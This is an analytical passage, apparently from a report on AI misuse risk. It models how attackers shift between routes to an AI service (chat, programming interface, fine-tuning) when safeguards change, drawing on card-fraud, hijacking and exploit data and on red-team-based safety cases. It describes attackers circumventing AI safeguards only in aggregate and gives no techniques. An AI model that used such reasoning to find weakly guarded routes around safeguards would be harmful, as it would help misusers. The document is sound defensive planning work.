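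*How well can I secure my system?* (Kordy and Wideł, 2017) gives the example of Eve, who wants the password to Bob's computer. She can guess it, or copy the file of scrambled passwords and run a cracking program on it. Bob can protect the file by encrypting his disk. If the encryption uses a second password, Eve can learn it by watching him type, unless he has had security training. If it uses a key stored on a separate disk, she can steal that disk. Bob can also defeat the cracking program by choosing a very strong password.

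The following costs are invented. Eve's costs are 10 to copy the file, 10 to crack it, 20 to watch Bob type, 50 to steal the key and 100 to guess the password. Bob's costs are 10 for encryption with a password, 20 for encryption with a key, 15 for training and 40 for the effort of using a very strong password.

| Bob's spending | Best set of defenses | Eve's cheapest attack | Eve's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
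| 0 | None | Copy and crack the file | 20 |
| 10 | Encryption with a password | Watch Bob type, then copy and crack | 40 |
| 20 | Encryption with a key | Steal the key, then copy and crack | 70 |
| 25 | Encryption with a password, and training | Guess | 100 |

The key is the best purchase at a budget of 20, but the best choice at 25 no longer includes it. Training is worthless alone but adds 60 to Eve's cost when Bob encrypts the disk with a password. The frontier also shows the point after which further spending would be wasted, because nothing in this tree makes guessing harder.

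A large tree has too many sets of defenses to check one by one. Kordy and Wideł instead extract each attack a sensible attacker might use, together with the smallest sets of defenses that would stop it. An optimization program then selects the best affordable set, for example the one that leaves the fewest attacks open or forces the attacker to spend the most. In the worst case, the extraction still grows exponentially with the size of the tree. The method also assumes that every attempted step succeeds and that no step appears twice, so an analyst has to draw a barrier shared by several routes only once.

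For the AI service, the analyst would use success probabilities in place of costs and take the largest at each OR gate. If hardening each route costs the same, the frontier runs from a success probability of 0.5 with no routes hardened to 0.4 with one, 0.1 with two and 0.05 with three. Most of the benefit comes with hardening the second route, so a developer who saw only the first step might wrongly conclude that hardening was poor value.

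### When a priority list still works

A single ranking is exactly right when each safeguard acts on a step that every route shares. Suppose three checks on new accounts cost the same and would let through 50%, 70% and 90% of attackers, independently of one another. As with the identity checks discussed earlier, attackers gain nothing by switching routes. The strictest check alone lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.25, the strictest two lower it to 0.175, and all three lower it to 0.158. The strictest check ranks first whatever the budget and whatever else the developer has bought.

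Safeguards can also be ranked if they only slightly reduce the chance of success on the attackers' best route. Suppose attacks through the chat application have a success probability 0.1 higher than attacks through the programming interface, and three filters would lower it by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The total reduction of 0.09 is less than the gap, so attackers keep using the chat application and the filters' benefits add up.

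If safeguards overlap but don't depend on one another, using a single ranking causes only a limited loss. Safeguards usually have diminishing returns when attempt shares are fixed, because two that protect the same route partly duplicate each other. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a single order can do at every budget when returns diminish. Adding the most useful item at each step always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for that number of items. The paper proves that there is always an order that achieves at least 73% at every number of items, though its method for finding that order requires knowing the best set of each size. In some problems, every order falls to 80% or less for at least one number of items.

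These guarantees don't apply when attackers switch routes, because closing one route can make it more valuable to close the next. A developer who must buy in stages then has to decide which stage matters more. Buying the filter first gives reductions of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.40 after one, two and three purchases. Closing A, then B, and buying the filter last gives 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40. If the stages last equally long, the developer should start with the closures. The filter should come first only if the wait between the first and second purchases is more than five times as long as the wait between the second and third.

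## Attackers who choose imperfectly or adapt slowly

Best response and fixed attempt shares are two extremes. In the three-route example, 28% of attempts don't use the best route, the chat application (route A), but attackers may still respond somewhat to new safeguards.

### Logit choice

Economists often describe such behavior with logit choice, a model in which people pick better options more often but not always. For the three routes, it gives

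share of route i = exp(k × pᵢ) / (sum of exp(k × p) over all routes)

The parameter k measures how strongly attackers favor routes that are more likely to succeed. At k = 0, defenses don't affect their choices and each route gets a third of the attempts. As k grows, attackers approach best response. The observed shares match k = 10, since exp(5), exp(4) and exp(1) are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, or 72.1%, 26.5% and 1.3% of their sum. At k = 10, a route whose success probability is 0.1 higher than another's attracts 2.7 times as many attempts.

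People may also prefer a route for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. *Fighting Pickpocketing using a Choice-based Resource Allocation Model* (Schlicher and Lurkin, 2022) gives each location a constant for its appeal to thieves, based on factors such as the number of tourists there or the distance from the thief's home. If routes also have constants like these, the same shares could come from attackers who ignore success probabilities and favor the chat application because it is more familiar. So the developer can't work out k from a single set of shares.

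It can estimate k by changing a safeguard and watching how the number of attempts on each route changes. Suppose A gets 2.7 times as many attempts as the programming interface (route B), and the change lowers A's success probability from 0.5 to 0.4. If k is 10, the two routes will then get the same number of attempts. If k is 5, A will still get 1.6 times as many as B, and if k is 0, the ratio will stay at 2.7.

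*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) recommends fitting the parameter k to observed attacks where a defender has such data, and otherwise suggests a value between 2 and 10, with 5 as a default. That range doesn't apply to the three routes, because k depends on the units of the attacker's payoff. In the paper's model, where payoffs run to tens of points, k = 2 means attackers are 7.4 times as likely to choose a target worth one point more than another. In the example, k = 2 would have the same effect only if one route always succeeded and the other never did.

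### Safeguards with negative importance

The marginal importance of a route is its Birnbaum importance, taken as a rate of change. Under logit choice, a small rise d in the success probability of route i affects the risk per attempt, R, in two ways:

1. Attempts already on the route succeed more often, which adds qᵢ × d to the risk.
2. The route attracts attempts from elsewhere. Its share grows by k × qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ) × d, and each attempt that moves gains the difference between pᵢ and the average success probability on the other routes. That difference, multiplied by (1 − qᵢ), equals pᵢ − R, so this effect adds k × qᵢ × (pᵢ − R) × d.

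Adding the two and dividing by d gives

marginal importance = qᵢ × [1 + k × (pᵢ − R)]

| Route | Fixed shares | Logit choice, k = 10 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chat application | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B, programming interface | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C, fine-tuning service | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0 |

The negative figure for C (fine-tuning) means that hardening it raises the risk. Only one in ten fine-tuning attempts succeeds, and attackers who leave this route move to others where 47% succeed on average. A route's importance is negative whenever its success probability is more than 1/k below the average risk, which here means below 0.368. The effect is small because few attackers use C, so cutting its success probability from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the risk only from 0.468 to 0.470.

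The same rule limits how far the developer should harden the other routes. B is above the threshold at 0.4, but lowering it helps only until it reaches about 0.37. Lowering it all the way to 0.05 raises the risk to 0.488. Hardening A reduces the risk to a minimum of about 0.362, when A is near 0.26. Lowering A further, to 0.05, brings the risk back up to 0.376, because 93% of attempts then go through B.

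Negative importance doesn't justify removing safeguards from C. Loosening them until 36% of attempts succeed would lower the risk to 0.456, because C would draw some attackers away from routes where they would succeed more often. But if every attempt on C succeeded, nearly all attackers would go there and the risk would be 0.995. A developer who loosened C's safeguards would be relying on an estimate of k that might be wrong, to reduce the risk by about 0.01.

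### When attackers can give up

These results assume that everyone who leaves a route takes another. Schlicher and Lurkin let thieves choose not to steal. In one of their examples, two locations are equally attractive, and a thief is equally likely to go to the first, go to the second, or give up. Extra protection at the first location lowers the probability that the thief goes there from 1/3 to 1/33. Half of the lost attempts move to the second location, and the other half are not made.

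Schlicher and Lurkin prove that in their model, adding protection at any location always reduces the total number of attempts if no other location loses protection. If another location does lose protection, a larger budget can lead to more attempts. With the same two locations, spending 2.5 units on one and 0.5 on the other leaves a 94% chance of an attempted theft, while spending one unit on each leaves 67%.

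Their result would rule out negative importance if the developer wanted to minimize attempts, but the developer wants to minimize successes. Fewer attempts can still produce more successes if the remaining attackers use better routes. The importance formula still holds when attackers can give up, but R becomes the expected number of successes per potential attacker, including those who never try. Giving up lowers R, so fewer routes fall below the threshold. C's importance becomes positive once more than about 57% of potential attackers give up.

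Suppose half of the attackers currently give up, so that R is 0.234. C's importance is still slightly negative, at −0.002, but there is no longer any danger of hardening A too much. Lowering A to 0.05 cuts R by 64%, to 0.084, because the fraction of attackers who give up rises from 50% to 78%.

This large benefit depends on how people switch under logit choice. Those who leave a route spread over the remaining options, including giving up, in proportion to those options' existing shares. This assumption may be unrealistic, since a fraudster shut out of the chat application may be much more likely to try the programming interface than to abandon fraud. Rahman and colleagues mention that nested logit, which treats some options as closer substitutes than others, could relax it.

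If the number of attempts is instead proportional to the average chance of success, hardening C increases both the number of attempts and the fraction that succeed, so negative importance gets worse. Hardening A to 0.26 would then cut total harm by 40%, but hardening it all the way to 0.05 would cut total harm by only 35%.

Better defenses can even make attackers try harder. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker and a developer race to find a flaw, and the attacker may at first search harder as the developer's testing improves, to stay competitive. With the figures from their experiment described earlier, and the repair rate held at 1, raising the testing rate from 1 to 1.67 increases the attacker's optimal effort from 1.58 to 1.67. The chance of a compromise still falls from 61% to 50%. A developer who judged the testing by the amount of attack activity would think it had failed.

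### How likely adaptation must be

The developer has to choose a defense before it knows how attackers will respond. The table compares spending all 30 units of budget on A with the minimax split of 20 on A and 10 on B.

| Units to A and B | Risk, fixed shares | Risk, logit choice (k = 10) | Risk, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0 | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.400 |
| 20, 10 | 0.297 | 0.287 | 0.300 |

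Suppose attackers adapt fully with probability a and otherwise don't adapt at all. The expected risk is 0.252 + 0.148 × a if the developer spends everything on A, and 0.297 + 0.003 × a if it splits the budget. These risks are equal when a is about 31%, and splitting is better when a is higher. The calculation is the same if a is the fraction of attackers who adapt. Intermediate divisions, such as 25 and 5, are never better than both of these options, because the expected risk changes linearly between them.

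If attackers follow logit choice and fixed preferences for the routes explain the rest of the observed shares, the break-even point is a little above k = 3. At that value, an advantage of 0.1 in success probability makes a route only 1.4 times as popular, so fairly weak adaptation is enough to favor the split.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made a similar comparison for a federal budget of $675 million spread over 47 American urban areas. Their attacker either sees the defenses and strikes where the expected loss is greatest, or chooses at random among the N most valuable areas regardless of the defenses. A plan designed for the first kind of attacker gave the lower expected loss unless the chance of facing the second kind exceeded a threshold, which was between 73% and 100% in their 12 main cases. The threshold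 stayed above 58% when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. The equivalent threshold for the three routes is 69%.

In their model, each extra dollar spent on an area adds less protection than the last, so a compromise between the two plans can be best. In one case, the second kind of attacker strikes either New York or Chicago. New York should receive $298 million if there is a 20% chance of facing this attacker, $323 million if the chance is 50%, and $400 million if it is certain.

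The better choice also depends on how long the safeguards will stay in place. Suppose that nobody has adapted on the day the developer changes its safeguards, and that a fifth of the remaining attackers adapt each month. At first, spending everything on A carries a lower risk than the split, 0.252 against 0.297. The split becomes the safer choice during the second month, and after a year its risk is 0.300, against 0.390 for A. Averaged over the whole period, the split has the lower risk if the safeguards stay in place for about four months or more. A developer who measured the results after only one month would wrongly conclude that spending everything on A was better.

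### Defenses that allow for a wrong model

Rahman and colleagues tested defenses in which the defender misjudges how reliably attackers choose their best option. In their simulations, the defender places decoys in a computer network with real, publicly recorded vulnerabilities. They designed defenses for logit attackers, whose reliability is set by a parameter, using values from 0.5 to 50. They then tested each defense against attackers across the same range. The logit defenses did better than a standard Stackelberg defense, which assumes attackers always choose their best option, in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed parameter was wrong by a factor of 100.

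In the main network of 16 machines, the logit defense's advantage was small, between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test of 25 payoff settings. The logit defense did slightly worse than the defense it was compared with, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against attackers who nearly always chose the single best target.

The advantage comes mainly from ties. A Stackelberg defense often leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the standard calculation assumes that the attacker chooses the one that hurts the defender least. An imperfect attacker spreads attempts across all of them. With an older set of severity scores, nine targets in the 16-machine network were tied, and the defender would lose between 63 and 92 points depending on which one was attacked. The standard calculation predicted a loss of 63, but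 the simulated loss was about 80.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this weakness is common. In almost all games where the defender's best commitment is to randomize, the attacker has another equally good reply that leaves the defender worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The 20–10 split leaves A and B tied at 0.3, but the tie is harmless if a success by either route does the same damage.

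The tie matters if a success through B does twice as much harm as one through A. For attackers who seek only success, the earlier solution of 19 units on A and 11 on B gives an expected harm of 0.31 under best response, because A is the better route by 0.02 and they all use it. Logit attackers with k = 10 respond only weakly to such a small difference. 42% of them still use B, which raises the expected harm to 0.41. Spending 14 units on A and 16 on B reduces it to 0.37, because the wider gap moves more of them to A and those who still use B succeed less often.

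Attackers may also spread their attempts deliberately. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models attackers who dislike uncertain rewards and can reduce that uncertainty by dividing their attacks among targets. In simulations based on data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread out over more targets, and a defender who planned for this could do better than one who ignored it. So when a developer sees attempts on several routes, those on the less rewarding routes aren't necessarily mistakes.

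### Waiting to see which route attackers use

A developer that can add safeguards later may not need to predict attackers' choices so precisely. Böhme and Moore (2010) study this possibility in their iterated weakest link model, which they illustrate with payment card fraud. It works as follows:

1. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and ranks them by how much it expects each to cost the attacker. The true costs differ from these estimates by an amount that depends on a level of uncertainty, σ.
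2. The defender decides how many attacks to block.
3. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still open, but only if it is profitable.
4. If an attack occurs, the defender bears the loss and learns which attack was the weakest link. It can block that one before the next round.

Böhme and Moore compare this with a static version in which the defender chooses its defenses only once. The return on security spending is the loss avoided minus the spending, as a percentage of the spending.

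| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: number of defenses | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Static: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Static: return on spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| Dynamic: initial number of defenses | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Dynamic: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Dynamic: return on spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

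In these calculations, an attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further attack $1,000 more than the one before. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, blocking the 11 cheapest attacks makes attacking unprofitable, because the cheapest one left costs $26,000. This explains why the defender uses 11 defenses when there is no uncertainty.

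At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), a defender with only one chance to buy defenses buys a twelfth in case its ranking is wrong. A defender that can wait starts with nine and adds others when attacks reveal where they are needed. It suffers more attacks but wastes less money, so its return is 53% instead of 31%. At higher uncertainty, the defender with one chance buys nothing because it knows too little about what to block, while the defender that can respond later still buys some protection at the start. Böhme and Moore also find that when uncertainty is moderate and defenses require a large initial investment, a defender that can wait should buy more of them at the start.

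Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attack does. With no uncertainty, 11 defenses prevent a loss of $25,000 per round at a return of 51.5%, which implies that each costs about $1,500 per round. Starting with nine instead of 12 therefore saves at most $4,500 per round. It also raises the frequency of attacks by 3.7 percentage points, which adds an average loss of $925 per round when each attack does $25,000 of damage. If the attack frequencies stayed the same but each attack did more than about $122,000 of damage, the extra losses would exceed the savings. At $100 million per attack, the extra losses would average $3.7 million per round.

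An average over many rounds is also the wrong measure if the first successful attack is catastrophic. The defender may have no later rounds in which to use what it learned, and better protection afterward can't undo the harm. Majumdar and Chavan similarly note that learning from incidents involving AI systems can prevent a repeat but not the first harm. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and note that public policy may need to correct for losses that fall on others. When someone misuses an AI model for fraud, most of the loss may fall on the victims rather than the developer, so waiting can be profitable for the developer but harmful overall.

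Testing can reveal weak routes without waiting for a real attack, but its speed depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and each round of testing tries one at random. Majumdar and Chavan's formula implies that repairing them all one at a time would take 519 rounds on average. If the attacks belonged to ten equal families and each repair blocked a whole family, it would take 29.

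The developer can also learn from failed attempts that attackers are moving to another route, but only if that route is already well protected. On the programming interface, the first success takes two and a half attempts on average, which leaves the developer almost no time to respond. If the success probability were 0.01, the first success would take an average of 100 attempts.

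## Evidence on how far attackers shift

Whether the developer should concentrate its budget on the chat application or split it depends on how many attackers switch routes, and how quickly. Banks, airports and software companies have made real attack routes harder to use, and their records give some idea of what share of blocked attempts reappears elsewhere, how soon, and how much harm they then do.

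### British payment cards

Before 2003, a thief with a stolen British payment card could use it in a shop by forging the owner's signature. Chip and PIN replaced the signature with a secret number, and the magnetic stripe with a computer chip that is much harder to copy. The rollout began in October 2003 and was due to finish in February 2006, according to Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*. Chip and PIN did not protect remote purchases (those made by internet, phone or mail order), because they don't use the chip.

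The table shows annual losses in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from APACS, the payments industry's association at the time, via the trade publication Electronic Payments International. The 2025 figures are from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 423.5 |
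| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 109.8 |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Card stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 594.9 |

Between 2004 and 2008, annual losses on lost and stolen cards, including those stolen in the post, fell by £123 million. Remote losses rose by £178 million and counterfeit losses by £40 million. Most of the counterfeiters copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips. Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* puts fraud abroad at 39% of all card fraud losses in 2007.

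The shift began before the rollout was complete. Remote losses rose 29%, from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005). Böhme and Moore, who developed the iterated weakest link model, say that the banks did not foresee how fast fraudsters would change tactics. Total losses were 15% lower in 2006 than in 2004 but 21% higher than in 2004 by 2008, so an analysis that stopped in 2006 would have missed the increase.

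Some of the increase in remote fraud would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online. APACS pointed out that online shopping grew by 524% between 2001 and 2008, while remote fraud grew by 243%. Its figures imply that remote fraud was already growing by about 16% a year from 2001 to 2004, and by about 21% a year after that. At the earlier rate, remote losses would have reached £276 million in 2008. They were actually £52 million higher, which is 42% of the £123 million fall in losses on the hardened routes. Including the rise in counterfeit fraud brings this to 75%.

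In the three-route example, hardening the chat application (route A) to 0.05 would produce ratios of 42% to 75% if between half and about nine tenths of its attackers moved to the programming interface (route B). The risk would then fall by 19% to 42%, instead of the 69% expected if attempt shares stayed fixed. This is only a rough guide, because the rollout had already begun by 2004 and the earlier trend might not have continued.

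Card fraud fell once the banks and merchants had protected the other routes too. Total losses dropped from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. Sullivan gives two reasons: more shops and cash machines in the rest of Europe had started to read chips, and more British online merchants were asking customers for a separate password. In surveys, the share of merchants using this password system rose from 25% in 2007 to at least 59% in 2011. The timing fits the gap formula, under which protecting the second-best route helps only after the best one has become harder.

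Losses have since risen again in pounds, but card spending has grown much faster. Fraud fell from 0.14% of card spending in 2004 to 0.057% in 2025. The number of remote purchase frauds rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses partly to the one-time passcodes that customers now need for many purchases. Criminals can trick people into revealing the passcodes, but they need many more victims to steal the same amount.

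### American payment cards

The United States began to switch to chip cards in 2015 and saw no comparable jump in remote fraud. Hayashi (2025) calculated the rate for debit cards from Federal Reserve data in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*. In the two years before the switch, remote fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 spent remotely. It rose by less than 2 cents in the two years after.

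Hayashi suggests that fraudsters had little reason to move. They could still copy magnetic stripes and often use stolen cards without a PIN. A companion paper, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), found that the rate of counterfeit fraud on these networks had not fallen. American companies had also adopted better protection for remote purchases by 2015 than other countries had when they introduced chips. In the example's terms, the defender had barely hardened A, and B was already difficult.

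The comparison with Britain is imperfect because the American figures are rates and the British ones are totals. The value of remote debit purchases on the three networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so the amount stolen could rise steeply while the rate hardly changed.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorists have less in common with people who commit fraud for money, but they also seem to switch methods. Hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, according to earlier research by William Landes described in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack.

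One study used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the level of each type of attack changed after a new policy began. Its model predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run and increased assassinations.

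It is hard to see why airport screening would protect diplomats. Enders and Sandler find that some types of attack are complements, meaning they tend to rise and fall together, so fewer hijackings could have led to fewer diplomatic incidents. But something else may have changed at about the same time, which would cast some doubt on the other effects.

*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, the pooled analysis found that tighter security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the total rose or fell. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely reanalyze the same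 events. The paper found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism.

Attack counts also don't measure how much harm each attack does. According to NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists turned from facilities to people, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

### Crime that doesn't move

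*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) describes a long line of criminological research on prevention in particular places. This research finds that displacement is far from inevitable, and that prevention often reduces crime in places or against targets that it did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

Measuring either effect requires a comparison with an unaffected area. In an invented example, a town fits better locks on one housing estate, and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 60. They rise from 100 to 110 on the estate next door and fall from 100 to 90 on a similar estate across town. If all three estates would have had 90 burglaries without the locks, the locks reduced burglaries on the first estate by 30, and 20 of those moved next door. Two thirds were therefore displaced, although the raw changes (a fall of 40 and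 a rise of 10) would give only a quarter. If burglaries next door had instead fallen to 80, the locks would have prevented another 10 there.

A safeguard can reduce misuse beyond what it covers when offenders don't know where the protection stops. A fraudster whose requests the chat application refuses may assume that the programming interface has the same filter and give up. The benefit lasts only until someone tries the interface and tells others that it lacks the filter.

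Hsu and Apel applied this approach to the metal detectors. They looked only at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, since these were the groups the detectors could have displaced. They then tested for changes in the groups' methods, targets and weapons. They found a complex mixture of displacement and diffusion, so even these groups did not move all their attacks elsewhere.

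### Cyberattackers who avoid new work

Software has thousands of known vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, but attackers ignore most of them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that attacks on the web use about 100 of 50,000 reported vulnerabilities. They explain this by the cost of writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An attacker who already has a working exploit will wait before paying for another. In their model the wait is

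T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each compromised computer, and M is the number of additional computers the new exploit could reach. λ is the rate at which owners repair their computers, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers income now to income later. The wait is longer if the exploit is expensive and shorter if it opens up many new targets.

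To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They paired successive attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second attack used the same vulnerability as the first. Across 2.3 million observations, the second attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the same one only after about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attackers also rarely used two exploits against the same version of a program.

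The main exception supports the theory. Attackers used two vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 that became public 98 days apart, but one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the other, so adding it took almost no extra work.

The study's data can't identify individual attackers, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern. The data are from 2013 or earlier. If AI tools make exploits easier to write, C falls and the model implies shorter waits.

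These attackers kept using old exploits because the old exploits kept working, so their behavior is not evidence that they would fail to switch if a defender blocked those exploits. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that it can take more than six months to repair 90% of vulnerable computers, but an AI developer can change the safeguards on its own service for everyone at once. In the formula, blocking the old exploit everywhere would raise M, because every computer the new exploit can reach would become an additional target, and a higher M shortens the wait.

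### What makes switching likely

How easily attackers can switch explains much of the difference between these cases. A criminal who has stolen card details can type them into a website without learning much new, while a cyberattacker who wants another exploit has to write or buy one. The Internet Explorer case supports this explanation, although it involves only one pair of vulnerabilities, because the attackers and software were of the same kind as in the rest of the study and the only difference was that switching was unusually easy.

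Switching methods can take skill as well as money. Someone who can write a persuasive chat request may not know how to prepare data for fine-tuning, even if the service is cheap. This barrier disappears if someone else publishes instructions or sells the finished method. Allodi and colleagues note that most mass attackers already get their tools from a shared pool.

The evidence that committed attackers shift more is weaker. People who depend on fraud for their income, or who belong to a group with a political cause, have more reason to look for another method than people acting on impulse. But Hsu and Apel's mixed results come from groups committed enough to attack aircraft, so commitment doesn't guarantee displacement.

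Visible defenses can make attackers switch before they have failed. CrimeSolutions notes that passengers can see metal detectors and know about them, and the same was true of chip and PIN. Attackers learn about a hidden defense by failing, so they shift later.

### When fixed probabilities are good enough

These findings help to show when a developer can reasonably hold attempt shares constant. Suppose it hardens route A to 0.05 and a fraction m of A's attackers move to B, where their chance of success is higher by 0.35. The fixed-probability calculation then underestimates the remaining risk by 0.721 × m × 0.35. It overstates the benefit by less than a tenth only if m is below about 12%, far less than the rough estimate from British card fraud. The error is small if any of the following holds:

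1. The other routes need skills, equipment or contacts that few of the present attackers have or can buy.
2. The developer will reassess the risk before many attackers can move. For the cyberattackers this could be a matter of years as long as their old exploits work, but for card fraud it was months.
3. The hardened route is still attractive enough that switching isn't worth the trouble, as with American cards.
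4. The remaining routes are no easier than the hardened one, so attackers gain nothing by moving.

The first three can justify holding shares constant when the developer strengthens a safeguard, but they are a poor basis for relaxing one. Attackers who avoid effort are drawn to easy routes. Removing the safeguards from fine-tuning would make an alternative easier, and the cyberattackers did adopt a second exploit when an alternative became easier. Lack of skill might still keep some people from misusing the unprotected service, but the developer would need evidence of that.

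### Shifts that the records miss

Fraud statistics usually count only successes. UK Finance leaves out attempts that cause no loss, so its figures reflect the share of attempts made by each route multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remote losses could therefore rise because more criminals chose that route or because the same number became better at it. An AI developer can tell these explanations apart if it can recognize and log both refused attempts at misuse and successful ones.

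Displaced attempts may also appear in different records. In authorized fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment and doesn't need to steal a card or password. UK Finance has no comparable figures for it before 2020, so nobody can tell from this series whether chip and PIN pushed criminals toward it. In 2025, losses from unauthorized fraud fell by £41 million, while those from authorized fraud rose by £92 million. This looks like displacement, but some investment and romance scams take years to come to light, and UK Finance says many of those recorded in 2025 probably started earlier.

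A study of a single method of attack can't detect displacement to other methods. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely. That is good evidence of the direct effect, but the result would be the same whether would-be hijackers gave up or planted bombs instead. An AI developer has the same difficulty telling whether people it has blocked gave up or moved to another company's model.

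### Rare and catastrophic misuse

Britain had millions of card frauds to count, but a developer worried about a catastrophe may have no cases at all. Suppose that a catastrophe by one route happens on average once in 20 years, and that hardening another route doubles this rate. The chance of seeing no catastrophe by the first route in ten years would be 61% without displacement and 37% with it, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against displacement. The expected counts would take 200 years to reach 10 without displacement and 20 with it. Even then, two routes with equal rates would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 20 about one time in ten.

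The developer could study common, less serious misuse instead, but the people responsible for it may behave differently from those who attempt serious misuse. Allodi and colleagues distinguish mass attackers from the few specialized groups that pursue particular targets and have the resources to tailor their attacks. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service, and ten of them switch to another route after the developer hardens the one they were using. Measured displacement is 1% overall, but if those ten are the only people capable of causing a catastrophe, it is 100% within that group.

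Terrorism is probably the closest comparison, since the attackers are determined and the harm is severe. The pooled estimate from the terrorism studies is consistent with other attacks fully replacing the hijackings, but it is too imprecise to establish this. In the three-route example, the developer should split its budget if it puts the chance of full adaptation above about 31%. The terrorism studies give a developer no good reason to assume a lower chance for determined attackers, nor would evidence that most ordinary misusers stick with the same route.

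## What AI misuse risk models assume about adaptation

A developer estimating risk has to assume something about how misusers switch routes, even with little direct evidence. Two models published in 2025 give enough detail to check what they assume. One estimates the risk that remains after a developer protects a single AI assistant, and the other estimates how much AI adds to nine kinds of cyberattack.

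### From testers' time to annual risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work toward the harm.

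The evidence comes from a red team, a group of testers whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer records how long each tester spends.
3. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker loses when the developer bans an account, and the developer adds this to the testers' times.
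4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), the time an attacker must spend on safeguards to get r requests fulfilled.

The "uplift model" then turns this curve into a yearly figure. Let p(t) be the chance that a novice who invests time t succeeds, f(t) the distribution of the time novices are willing to invest, a the number of attempts per year, and D the damage from a success. Then

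expected annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded one. The difference is the uplift, meaning the harm that the assistant adds. Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests per week to an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q weeks, and safeguards delay the same progress by E(r):

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

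In a hypothetical case, a novice needs 40 answers and asks for 10 a week. Once they have the answers, they have a 20% chance of success. Getting past the safeguards takes six weeks in total. There are ten attempts a year, and each success causes $100 million in damage.

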